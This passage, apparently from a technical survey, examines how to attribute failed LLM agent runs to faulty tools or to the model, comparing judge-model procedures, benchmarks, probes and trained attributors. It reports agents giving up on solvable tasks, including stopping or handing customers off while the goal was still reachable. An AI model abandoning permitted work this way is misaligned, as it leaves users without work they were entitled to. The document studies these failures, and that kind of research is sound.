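0.588 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268

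This gives *d* ≈ 0.44, so agents caught about 44% of the wrong values, not 59%. The same correction lowers the rate for explicit errors from 91% to 88%.

An agent that doubts every tool response would catch every wrong value but be useless. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) gives some idea of how rare suspicious results are. Its program learned rules for 427 tools from earlier responses of real web services, then checked new responses that the services had marked as successful. It flagged 0.80% of them, all from 54 tools. A flag doesn't prove that a response is wrong, and rules like these could miss a believable wrong price, so the true rate of wrong responses is unknown.

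Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tool results are wrong. At Kraishan's rates, an agent would treat 59 of the wrong results as problems, along with 2,653 of the 9,900 correct ones. About one in 46 of the results it treated as problems would be wrong. Some of these reactions may be harmless remarks, but stopping to ask the user each time would mean interrupting after more than a quarter of its calls.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures the opposite mistake, in which the agent doesn't use a tool's correct answer. In 750 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value, such as a stock price, that differs from what the model probably remembers. The agent is correct if it uses the returned value. If it calls the tool but leaves the result out of its answer, the label is "Result-Ignore".

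Of 19 models, 17 ignored the tool's result in fewer than 6% of these tasks, while Llama-3.1-70B did so in 11% and Llama-3.1-8B in 30%. A more common failure was not calling the tool at all, in 12 to 29% of the tasks depending on the model. Under a stricter automatic check, the median rate of ignored results for the 17 models was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values may compete with the tool's answer, but treats the comparison between the two fields as descriptive. Each task has a single turn, so an agent can't look for a second source.

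ToolFailBench and ToolMaze can reward opposite reactions to what looks like the same event, a tool returning a surprising value without an error. In one, a good agent accepts the value, and in the other, it retries or looks elsewhere. A label that depends only on whether the tool was right would penalize agents for something they couldn't see. An agent can partly avoid this problem by reporting the tool's value and adding that it looks unusual, which would still meet Soni's definition of a correct answer.

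Agents can also fail by giving up on solvable tasks. In PlanBench-XL, when no tools were replaced, 77.3% of GPT-5.4's failures ended with the model saying it could not determine the answer, although it was told in the prompt that every task was solvable. With replaced tools, the share was 80.6%. Giving up is better than inventing an answer, but each task had a working route to the solution.

### Four criteria for a missed detection

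Whether an agent should have caught a wrong result depends on four questions:

1. Did the run contain contrary evidence, such as the invoice, an earlier tool result or a warning in the tool's description?
2. Was the value implausible on its face, like a negative stock count or a refund status of "tuna"?
3. Was there a cheap check that could have exposed the error?
4. How costly was the mistake, and could anyone have undone it?

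The four questions fit into one comparison. Let *p* be the probability, given what the agent had seen, that the value is wrong enough to change the decision. Let *d* be the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss that the check would prevent and *c* the cost of the check. The agent should check if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Contrary evidence and implausibility raise *p*. The third question concerns *d* and *c*, and the fourth concerns *L*.

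In the filter example, suppose that going without the filters costs the user $10 in trouble, and that asking the user costs $0.50 in lost time and always settles the matter. The agent should then ask when *p*, the chance that the filters really fit the budget, is above 5%. In the earlier illustration, *p* was 2% without the invoice, so asking is worth $0.20 and the agent can decline without asking. With the invoice, *p* was 50%, so asking is worth $5.00 and the agent should have asked.

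These numbers are invented, but they show how the criteria interact. If a factory would lose $1,000 without the filters, a question is worth $20 even at 2%, so the agent should ask even if it has no invoice. The type of check also matters. Calling the price tool again costs almost nothing, but if the tool is permanently broken, it returns $41.00 again, so *d* is close to zero. For a one-off fault like those in ToolMaze, a second call is the best check available.

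An annotator can apply a simpler rule without estimating the probabilities. The annotator should record a missed detection if the agent had contrary evidence or an implausible value and neither checked it nor told the user. The same applies if the agent took a high-stakes or irreversible step on a single unchecked result when an easy and useful check was available. Otherwise, the annotator should attribute the failure to the tool alone.

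| Case | Contrary evidence | Implausible on its face | Verdict if the agent does nothing about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter order, no invoice | None | No | Tool fault, nothing missed |
| Filter order, invoice | The invoice | No | Tool fault, missed detection |
| Refund status "tuna" | None needed | Yes | Tool fault, missed detection |
| Tool that is described as unreliable | Its description | Varies | Model error |
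| Sound share price that differs from the model's memory | Only its memory | No | No fault, since using the price is correct |

The fourth case comes from PlanBench-XL, which includes tools whose descriptions warn that they may return outdated or wrong information. Such a tool behaves as described, so relying on it without checking its output is a model error, as with WorkBench's documented search limit.

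The last case depends on whether the model's own memory counts as contrary evidence. Memory should count for little on facts that change, such as share prices, because the tool is there to supply a newer value, but it can count for a lot on facts that don't change. If a calculator returns 820 for 20 × 14, the model can redo the multiplication, and the answer is implausibly large even before it does.

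### Where existing labels put the case

Some labelling schemes have a category for tool trouble that doesn't cover a silent wrong value. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses "System Failure" for connectivity problems, such as a service that the agent can't reach, so a price tool that promptly returns $41.00 doesn't fit. One of the paper's judge prompts does include a useful test for contrary evidence. For each suspected error, the judge must quote both the agent's bad action and what it contradicts, which can be a policy, an earlier tool output or the user's stated intent. The judge can quote the $14.00 in the invoice version but has no contradicting evidence to quote in the no-invoice version.

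*APEX-Accounting* (2026) has several categories that nearly fit this case. "Tool output misinterpretation" means that the agent misunderstood what a tool returned, but the filter agent understood $41.00 correctly. "Verification failure" means that the agent didn't fully verify its final output before submitting it. That could apply to either version of the filter order, since the definition doesn't require the agent to have had a reason for doubt. "Self-correction failure" means that the agent didn't catch its own error, but the wrong price was the tool's error.

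*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) has a narrower category, "Self-Assessment", for an agent that submits its work despite explicit evidence that the final output is wrong, typically a coding agent that submits after seeing its tests fail. The invoice is less explicit evidence than a failed test, so an annotator could reasonably leave the filter agent out of this category. It fits the ToolMaze agent that recognised the corrupt data and carried on better.

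The closest label is "sanity ignorance", which Zhu and colleagues use in their case studies for an agent that uses a corrupted output without verifying it. The label directly describes a missed detection, but it applies whether or not the agent had any reason to doubt the output, so it would cover both versions of the filter order.

A separate field for missed detection could be added to any of these schemes without changing their other categories. For the invoice run, the origin would be the price tool, the missed detection would be "yes", and the evidence would be the invoice line with the $14.00. Requiring annotators to quote something the agent had already seen limits hindsight. Nobody has measured how well annotators agree on such a field, but Kraishan's results suggest keeping it to yes or no. When the labels separated agents that noticed a problem from agents that noticed it and explained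 it away, chance-corrected agreement between the hand coding and the model was only 0.47. With two labels it rose to 0.69.

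## Asking a language model to find the faulty step

The experts who labelled Who&When spent 27 minutes on each failed run. A developer with thousands of failed runs can't do that, but a judge model is much faster. The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a short prompt and no extra training. Researchers have tested such judges mostly on the 184 runs of Who&When, measuring whether they can identify the agent and step that went wrong, not whether they can tell if a tool or the model was at fault.

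### Three procedures and their costs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced three procedures that later studies still use for comparison.

In the first method, the judge receives the task and the whole record in one prompt. It names the responsible agent and the step where the first mistake happened, and gives a reason.

In the second method, a program shows the judge the record one step at a time, keeping earlier steps visible. After each new step, the judge says whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution. The program stops at the first "yes" and reports that step and the agent that took it. If the judge never says yes, the method gives no answer.

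In the third procedure, the judge reads the whole record and says which half is more likely to contain the most critical mistake. The program then shows the judge only that half and repeats the question until one step remains. A record with 100 steps takes seven rounds.

In the table below, *C* is the length of the task and instructions in tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text. The record has *n* steps averaging *T* tokens each, and the step-by-step search stops at step *k*. The measured costs are for GPT-4o on the long records in Who&When.

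| Procedure | Input tokens | Measured tokens | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | *C* + *nT* | 17,106 | Right agent, wrong step |
| One step at a time | *kC* + *Tk*(*k* + 1)/2 | 87,720 | Stops at an earlier, harmless step |
| Halving | about *C* log₂ *n* + 2*nT* | 34,659 | Picks the wrong half and can't go back |

The step-by-step search uses a lot of compute because the judge rereads the earlier steps every time. A false alarm also ends the search early, so later mistakes are harder to reach. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has an 81% chance of reaching a mistake at step 5 (0.95⁴), but only a 23% chance of reaching one at step 30 (0.95²⁹).

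Errors also accumulate with repeated halving. A judge that picks the correct half 90% of the time gets through seven rounds without an error only 48% of the time. The judge also loses context with each round. In the invoice version of the filter order, the invoice could be in the first half of the record and the refusal in the second. A judge that has moved on to the second half can no longer see the invoice, which shows that the refusal was a mistake.

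### The 2025 results

The first tests used GPT-4o, with and without the correct answer to the task in the judge's prompt. Each cell below shows agent accuracy, then step accuracy, in percent. The short records come from the automatically assembled teams and the long ones from Magentic-One.

| Procedure | Short, answer shown | Short, no answer | Long, answer shown | Long, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
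| Whole record at once | 54.3 / 12.5 | 51.1 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 5.3 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 / 25.5 | 26.0 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 7.0 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| Halving | 44.1 / 24.0 | 30.1 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 36.2 / 6.9 |
| Random guess, as published | 29.1 / 19.1 | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 | 12.0 / 4.2 |

The paper's summary gives a best agent accuracy of 53.5% and a best step accuracy of 14.2%, but these come from different procedures. The first is the average of the four columns for judging the whole record at once, and the second is the same average for judging one step at a time. Both averages give the 58 long records as much total weight as the 126 short ones.

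The paper also reports that some methods did worse than random guessing, but the 19.1% step accuracy it gives for random guessing on the short records looks too high. These records average 8.7 entries, and Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, put the chance of a correct random guess at 12.0%. By that figure, the whole-record judge did about as well as random guessing on the short records, not worse.

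A tougher comparison is with a rule that ignores the content of the record. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the short records, better than any of the 2025 results there. On the long records, always naming the last step is right 12.1% of the time, while the best judge in the table reached 8.8%. A combined procedure, in which the whole-record judge picked the agent and a step-by-step search then covered only that agent's steps, reached 12.3% using 149,177 tokens.

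Showing the judge the correct answer helped most on the short records. Step accuracy rose from 15.3% to 25.5% for the step-by-step search and from 16.6% to 24.0% for halving. On the long records, step accuracy differed by at most one run. A developer has the correct answer when testing on a benchmark but usually not when a deployed agent fails. Knowing the answer can also mislead a judge through hindsight, as it does annotators, making the refusal in the no-invoice version of the filter order look like a mistake.

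Accuracy fell as the records got longer, and all three procedures had step accuracy close to zero on records of 93 to 130 steps. The ranking changed when answers within five steps of the label counted as correct. On the long records, the whole-record judge came that close in 43.1% of runs, compared with 36.2% for halving and 33.6% for the step-by-step search. A random guess on a 52-step record, about the average length, would be that close at most 21% of the time.

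With all three procedures, the judges identified which member of the Magentic-One team caused the most failures, even though they often blamed the wrong member in individual runs.

### Counting the steps

Some of the poor results probably came from the judge miscounting entries. The original whole-record prompt includes instructions for numbering the entries from zero, but the judge has to count them itself. In the other two procedures, the program keeps count.

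Naagarajan and Streif gave GPT-4o the whole record with the steps already numbered. It found the labelled step in 30.2% of the short records and 17.2% of the long ones, compared with at most 13.5% and 5.3% in 2025. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the numbering may not explain the whole gain.

*DeFA* supports the same conclusion. It ran the three original procedures on all 184 records with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the range across these models, in percent.

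| Procedure | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 62.0–62.5 | 14.7–17.9 | 46.2–46.7 |
| One step at a time | 41.3–46.7 | 22.3–27.2 | 41.3–41.8 |
| Halving | 54.9–64.1 | 31.5–37.5 | 44.6–49.5 |

The whole-record judge was the worst at naming the exact step, but about as good as the others at getting within one step of it. A judge that finds the right part of the record but miscounts the steps would produce this pattern. The researchers converted every answer to the benchmark's own numbering before scoring, so confusion over whether steps are numbered from zero or one is unlikely to be the only cause. Getting within one step is also easier than it sounds, because a random guess on a nine-step record does so up to a third of the time.

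Halving found the exact step most often with all three models, and it is the best value of the three methods, at roughly twice the cost of the whole-record prompt. The step-by-step search barely beat the score of about 22% overall that a program would get by always naming the second step on short records and the ninth on long ones, without reading their contents.

### Newer models

The best published results from plain prompting come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, who tested five commercial models on Who&When:

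| Model | Short: agent | Short: step | Long: agent | Long: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

These percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long records, about half of each group. On that basis, 52.4% of the short records would be 33 of 63, and 35.7% of the long ones would be 10 of 28. The 95% interval for the long records is about 21% to 54%. Opus 4.8 leads on the long records by a single run, so the test can't show which of the top three is best.

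The newer models do make some use of the records' content. The leading ones score well above the best rule that ignores the content and always names the same step, which gets 26.0% on the short records and 13.4% on the long ones. But the improvement since 2025 is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. The best step accuracy is now 52% on the short records and 39% on the long ones, compared with 30% and 17% for GPT-4o reading numbered steps.

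Even that comparison may make the newer models look better than they are. Zheng and colleagues report that the long records average 29 steps, while Naagarajan and Streif measured an average of 51.6 across all 58. If the 28 test records were shorter than the rest, they were also easier. The commercial models ran through the developer kit of Cursor, a coding agent, and Cursor's harness may also have affected the scores.

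### What small models' activations contain

A language model turns the text it reads into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Zheng and colleagues tested whether the activations contain more information about the faulty step than the answers do. They used seven small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

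They first had each model read a record and saved its activations at the end of every step, at two places in each of the model's layers. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on records with known labels. The probe computes one score per step:

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the standardised list of activations, and *w* and *b* are the weights the probe learns. On a new record, the probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

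On the short records, the probes found the labelled step in 36.5% to 47.6% of runs, depending on the model. The models' own answers found it in 11.1% to 23.8%, using the best of three prompting methods for each model. On the long records, the probes found it in 17.9% to 28.6% of runs and the answers in 3.6% to 17.9%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name implies that the probe only reads out information already in the model, but the probe also learned from other labelled records in the same dataset. It could have learned which positions are often labelled faulty, such as the second step. Position can't explain all of the probes' success on the short records, because they beat the 26.0% accuracy of always naming the second step. The evidence from the long records is weaker, since the probes were right on 5 to 8 of 28 runs and always naming the ninth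 step would be right on about 4. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of records for choosing among the dozens of probes per model, and picking the best one by its test score would inflate the results.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to get the models to give better answers, using a method they call grafting. It works on attention heads, the parts of a model that decide which earlier text to draw on at each point:

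1. Find the "locator" heads. When the model is about to answer, these heads put most of their weight on the labelled step more often than other heads do.
2. Find the "writer" heads, which contribute most directly to the step number the model gives.
3. On a new record, let the locator heads vote for a step.
4. Adjust the output of the writer heads so that it favours the number of the winning step.

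The method needs labelled records to find the locator heads but none afterwards. Grafting beat the best prompting method for all seven models on both groups of records, with step accuracies of 22.2% to 38.1% on the short records and 10.7% to 28.6% on the long ones. These results are better evidence of unused information in the models than the probe results are, because the answer comes from the model itself. But the locator heads were also chosen with labels, so they may favour certain positions too.

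The probes are useful to developers only for small models that run on their own machines, since providers of commercial models don't usually share activations. GPT-5.6 Terra's plain answers were also better than any of the probes on the short records.

### What a low step accuracy means

A judge can name a reasonable step and still get no credit. In one run from *DeFA*, a team of agents had to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison at step 16, and at step 19 the team reported five shared films instead of six. The labeled faulty step is step 16, so a judge that names step 19 is marked wrong, even though it noticed the same error at a later step.

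This run also shows how correctly identifying the faulty step can help separate tool faults from model errors. An engineer who knows that the trouble began at step 16 only needs to look at the table from step 12 to see that the tool's output was right and the agent misread it.

Many records also contain several errors. TRAIL is a dataset of 143 agent runs in which people marked every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one error in 81.1% of the runs, and four on average. Xu and Gao (2026) acknowledge in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that their scores count a judge as wrong when it blames a different but equally valid step. For this reason, and because the experts who labeled Who&When had doubts about their own labels, even an excellent judge would not score 100%.

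Some failed runs have no step that ruined them. Naagarajan and Streif looked for such steps in 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent on TAU-bench. At each point in a run, they applied the reference solution's actions to check whether the database could still reach the correct final state. One of the agent's actions made the goal unreachable in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible, and by convention the step where it gave up is labelled as the faulty one. The share ranges from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for a telephone-support benchmark.

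This convention affects the scores. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and GPT-4o did worse because it tended to name an early cause. Stating in the prompt that giving up counts as the decisive step raised the accuracy of another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. The filter order is a run of this kind because the agent could still have placed the order after refusing.

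High step accuracy can also be misleading, because a procedure can find the faulty step and still misidentify the error. On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a dataset whose makers inserted the errors, the three plain procedures in *DeFA*'s tests found the step 64% to 72% of the time but named the type of error correctly in only 24% to 28% of runs. Choosing at random among the 14 error types that *ReCast* counts in the dataset's text runs would be right about 7% of the time.

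Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step without the rest of the run. From the agent's written reasoning, it found the inserted error in 95% and 100% of runs on two agent systems in Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in 56% to 59% of runs on the second system. Their accuracy dropped by 42 to 46 percentage points when the record left out the agent's reasoning, which is another reason to log it.

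Xu and Gao found that a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% on AFTraj, a dataset that mixes inserted and natural failures. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Their equal overall scores depend on the proportion of inserted to natural errors in the test set, and a developer whose agents fail naturally would do much better with GPT-4.1. However, all the coding failures in the dataset were inserted, so part of the difference between the results on inserted and natural errors may come from the type of task.

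### From flags to a share of failures

To tell environment faults from model faults, a developer has to ask the judge a different question, such as whether the environment caused the failure. How much to trust a yes depends on the judge's accuracy and on how common environment faults are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that environment faults cause 15% of 1,000 failures. The judge flags 80% of those runs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

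| | Environment fault | Other cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 85 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 205 of the failures (20.5%) as environment faults, and 120 of those flags (59%) are right. The flags are still useful for deciding which runs to read first, because 205 runs picked at random would contain only about 31 environment faults. But reporting that the environment caused 20.5% of the failures would overstate its share by more than a third.

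With π as the true share of environment faults, *c* as the share of them that the judge catches and *w* as the share of other failures that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is:

*c*π / (*c*π + *w*(1 − π))

For the same judge, this share falls to 30% if the environment causes 5% of failures and rises to 84% if it causes 40%. Naagarajan and Streif apply the formula to a monitor that only detects whether a run failed. The monitor catches 63.2% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, so if 5% of runs fail, only about a quarter of its alerts are correct.

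The flagged share can be corrected with a hand-labelled sample. If *f* is the share of failures that the judge flags, then *f* = *c*π + *w*(1 − π), which gives:

π = (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose engineers label 400 randomly chosen failures by hand and find 60 environment faults. The judge flagged 48 of those 60 and 34 of the other 340, so *c* is 80% and *w* is 10%. The corrected share is (0.205 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 15%.

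The sample alone gives 60 of 400, or 15%, so the correction adds little the first time. It becomes useful when new failures arrive, because it needs no new labels. If the judge flags 27.5% of the next month's failures, the formula gives 25%.

The formula works only while the judge's accuracy stays the same, and judges miss silent faults more often than loud ones. If most of the new faults were silent and the judge caught only 40% of all the new faults, it would flag 17.5% of failures when the true share was 25%, and the formula would estimate that share at 10.7%.

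A safer method is to label a few runs from both piles every month, as in the audit of both passes and failures. In the first month, engineers might check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs and find 59 and 4 environment faults:

0.205 × 0.59 + 0.795 × 0.04 ≈ 15%

The margin of error is about 3.6 points, compared with about 5 points for 200 runs chosen at random without a judge. Checking only the flagged runs would give 12%.

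Small samples make any of these corrections unreliable. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a rule-based program that looks for faulty tool calls in agents' runs. In 27 hand-labelled cases, the program flagged none of the 21 clean ones and 3 of the 6 with a problem. Zero wrong flags in 21 cases is compatible with a true wrong-flag rate of up to about 13%. In the example above, with 20.5% of failures flagged and a catch rate of 80%, the estimated share of environment faults is 26% if the wrong-flag rate is zero and 11% if it is 13%. The catch rate is even less certain, since 3 out of 6 is compatible with anything from about 12% to 88%.

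## Methods that improve on a plain judge

The best plain judges identified the step labelled as the cause of failure in about half of the short Who&When records and about four in ten of the long ones. Researchers have tried to improve on this by giving the judge more evidence, rerunning the agent from a suspected step, and training a model for the task. Few of these methods can attribute a failure to the environment.

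### Testing each step against written rules

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, borrow the idea of a contract from software engineering, where explicit conditions make misuse of a program visible. Their program, AgentRx, works in three stages:

1. A model writes the rules. Some come from the tools' descriptions and the company's policy and apply to the whole run. Others apply to a single step, and the model derives them from the task and everything that has happened so far.
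2. AgentRx tests each step against the rules that apply to it. Code checks structured data, such as the arguments of a tool call, and a language model checks the rest. Each broken rule goes into a list, along with the evidence.
3. A judge reads the run, the list and a checklist of questions about each type of failure. It then names the critical step and its category, and it may overrule the list.

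In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a rule requiring this number to match the tool's response, counted the options itself and recorded the mismatch. A similar rule could expose the conflicting prices in the invoice version of the filter order.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs, which took people 62.5 hours to label. Each run's critical step is the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, and it gets a single category. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and leave one run without a category.

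| Category | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent misreads what a tool returned | 52 |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent departs from its instructions or plan | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacks information it needs to finish | 21 |
| Invention of new information | The agent adds or changes facts without a source | 17 |
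| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstands the user's goal | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks the agent | 10 |
| System failure | The agent can't connect to a tool | 8 |
| Intent not supported | No tool exists for the request | 6 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent calls a tool with missing or malformed inputs | 1 |

The only category for a tool that has stopped working is system failure, which covers only connection problems. Two other categories can also involve causes outside the agent's control, since a website may refuse access or the developer may not have supplied the necessary tool. No category fits a tool that promptly returns a wrong price. A judge that follows the definitions can only label the no-invoice run "inconclusive", which doesn't identify the tool as the cause.

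The next table compares AgentRx with a plain judge, both running on GPT-5. Flash is a Microsoft system whose agents follow a troubleshooting guide for cloud incidents. The mixed group comes from nine other sets of tasks.

| Runs | Plain judge, right step | AgentRx, right step | Plain judge, right category | AgentRx, right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench retail (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
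| Flash (42) | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Mixed (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

Averaged over all 170 runs, AgentRx raises step accuracy from about 49% with the plain judge to 56%. The paper's headline improvement of 75% is relative to prompts adapted from Who&When, which did worse than the plain judge. Each AgentRx figure is the best of several configurations tested on the same runs. On Flash, the configuration with the highest step accuracy used only the checklist, without the list of violations.

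AgentRx's results by failure category on TAU-bench are more useful for telling environment failures from model failures. Of the 39 runs, 13 failed because of missing information, two because of a missing tool and one because of a lost connection. AgentRx never identified either of the first two causes. It identified the lost connection in two of three attempts, so the published improvement from 0% to 66.7% on system failures comes from a single run.

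The rules can also point the judge to the wrong cause. In one Flash run, a database query failed because of a problem at the database's endpoint, so the right label was system failure. But most of the listed violations were about whether the agent had chosen the approved query and the right group of servers, which suggested an agent error. AgentRx has an optional stage in which a model removes doubtful rules before the judge sees the results.

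A plain judgement cost $0.05 per run, and AgentRx cost $0.18 when it wrote all its rules at once. Writing them step by step cost more but generally worked better on long runs.

### Following an error back to its source

A broken rule may result from an earlier mistake. *FALAT* (Rafi, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the step that introduces an error from the steps that pass it on. It first describes how the task should go, using the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the failed answer. It leaves the run's intermediate steps out of this input so that the agent's mistaken reasoning doesn't shape the description. A model then summarises the run at two levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.

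For each pair of suspicious steps, the model chooses one of six labels. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, be unrelated to it, introduce a new error or correct the old one. The sixth label, a dead end, means that no later step uses the earlier step's result. If a step only builds on a corrupted result, the method looks further back. It drops errors that the agent corrected and results that no later step used.

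In the film-counting run from the last section, one agent left out *Demon Slayer* at step 16 and the team reported the wrong total at step 19. Under these labels, step 19 builds on step 16, so step 16 should be the answer.

FALAT keeps up to three candidate steps. A model judges whether correcting each one would restore the expected outcome, without rerunning the agent. FALAT then compares the chosen step with those up to two steps away, and the model must give reasons for and against each.

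FALAT can come close to finding a tool fault because each step includes the observation that came back, and the question about a fix covers the step's output as well as the agent's decision. In the no-invoice run, replacing $41.00 with $14.00 at the price lookup would restore the order, so FALAT could correctly pick the lookup. But its answer consists of a step and an agent, so it would name the agent that called the tool.

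On Who&When, FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0% of the short records with MiniMax 2.5 and in 29.1% of the long ones with DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier method that turns the record into a causal graph, reached 37.3% and 10.3% with the same two models. Rafi and colleagues don't compare FALAT with a plain prompt to the same model. Their plain-prompt figures come from earlier work with other models. The best of those, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 38.8% on the short records and 18.9% on the long ones.

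FALAT was tested with its parts removed one at a time, using GPT-5.4-Mini as the model. Removing the labels between steps lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on the short records and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the long ones, where the drop amounts to about two of 58 runs. Removing the layered summaries lowered accuracy more, by 10.3 points on the short records and 5.0 on the long ones. Much of FALAT's advantage may therefore come from how it presents a long record to the model.

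### Marking suspects before the verdict

*Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a two-stage method. The first stage collects a small set of suspicious steps. Unlike in the halving method, a judge then rereads the whole record, with a note to pay special attention to those steps.

Sun and colleagues collect suspect steps in two ways. The first continues the step-by-step search past its first "yes" until it has enough suspects. The second looks for agents that act outside their role or repeat a command. In one long record, a file-reading agent ended the task at step 32 without reporting to the agent in charge. Only the agent in charge should end a task, so the method marked step 32, which was the labelled step.

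With GPT-4o on the long records, the two patterns raised step accuracy from 3.5% for the whole-record judge to 27.8%. Without the repeated-command pattern, accuracy was 13.0%. The full method used 24,657 tokens, compared with 17,106 for the plain judge and 111,310 for the extended step-by-step search.

In a control experiment on the short records, the patterns reached 33.3% and randomly chosen steps reached 31.8%, so the choice of suspects added little. Random steps may have done nearly as well because a list of step numbers helps the judge count, as numbered steps seemed to do in Naagarajan and Streif's test. On the long records, random suspects reached 14.8%, so choosing the right ones did help there.

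Two details weaken the long-record result. Sun and colleagues chose the set size on the same records they used for testing, and they tested on 54 long records, while the plain-judge figures come from all 58.

Repeated commands often follow a tool failure, and Sun and colleagues mark both the commands and the responses to them. These marks could help a reader find a broken tool, but the method reports only an agent and a step.

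### Changing the step and running the agent again

FALAT predicts whether a fix would restore the outcome, but researchers can also make the fix and observe the result. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and collected 400 trajectories, 188 of which ended in an incorrect patch. They extracted about 191 checkable claims per run, such as what an existing function returns, from the models' written reasoning. An assessment agent then checked each claim against the code and documentation.

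At least 9.6% of the claims were false, but 96.7% of the successful runs contained false claims too. The researchers therefore traced the defects in all 188 bad patches by hand and attributed 127 of the patches to a false claim. They then restored the run to just before the agent submitted its work, corrected one such claim and let the agent continue.

The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases. Only 11.5% of the corrections led to a passing run, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour. Correcting all the linked claims resolved 11.7% of the failed tasks.

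If a re-execution test counts a step as a cause only when correcting it turns the final score into a pass, most of these diagnoses would fail, even though the correction usually fixed the defect it targeted. Checking the specific defect as well as the score avoids this problem, but someone has to know what the defect is.

Restarting a run just before submission takes few extra steps, but testing a step in the middle takes many more. If a method suggests three suspect steps, all about halfway through a 120-step coding run, then running five continuations with a correction and five without for each suspect makes 30 continuations of about 60 steps each. That is about 1,800 steps in total, or 15 times the length of the original run.

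Continuations without a correction are easy to leave out. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) diagnosed failed runs of an agent on GLM-5.1, added advice based on the diagnosis to the agent's instructions, and restarted the tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* reports using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and its percentages fit 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from tau2-bench. On those counts, the agent originally failed 57 tasks. It then solved 28 of them with advice from the paper's own method, TrajDebug, 24 with advice from a plain prompt, and 20 with general reflection on the failed run.

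The four-task difference between TrajDebug and a plain prompt could easily be chance. The results table also has no row for rerunning the tasks without advice, so it doesn't show how many of the 28 would have succeeded anyway. If a tool had failed briefly in the original run, the new run could succeed because the tool was working again, but the success would be attributed to the advice.

Some environments can't be restored to an earlier state. Oh and colleagues point out that once an agent has sent emails or deleted files, an engineer can't go back and retry the same step repeatedly. If a run touched a real customer or a live payment system and no isolated copy exists, the engineer has only the record of that run to work from.

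### Training a model to find the step

A model trained to attribute failures avoids both the long prompts and the re-runs. Rafi and colleagues describe one, AgenTracer, which was trained on artificial counterfactual failures. They report that its 8-billion-parameter version found the labelled step in 37.3% of the short Who&When records and 20.7% of the long ones, close to the best plain prompt in their comparison on both sets.

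StepFinder also learns to attribute failures from deliberately corrupted runs. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained it using a 9-billion-parameter model, it found the faulty step in 15.9% of the short records, which is worse than always guessing the second step.

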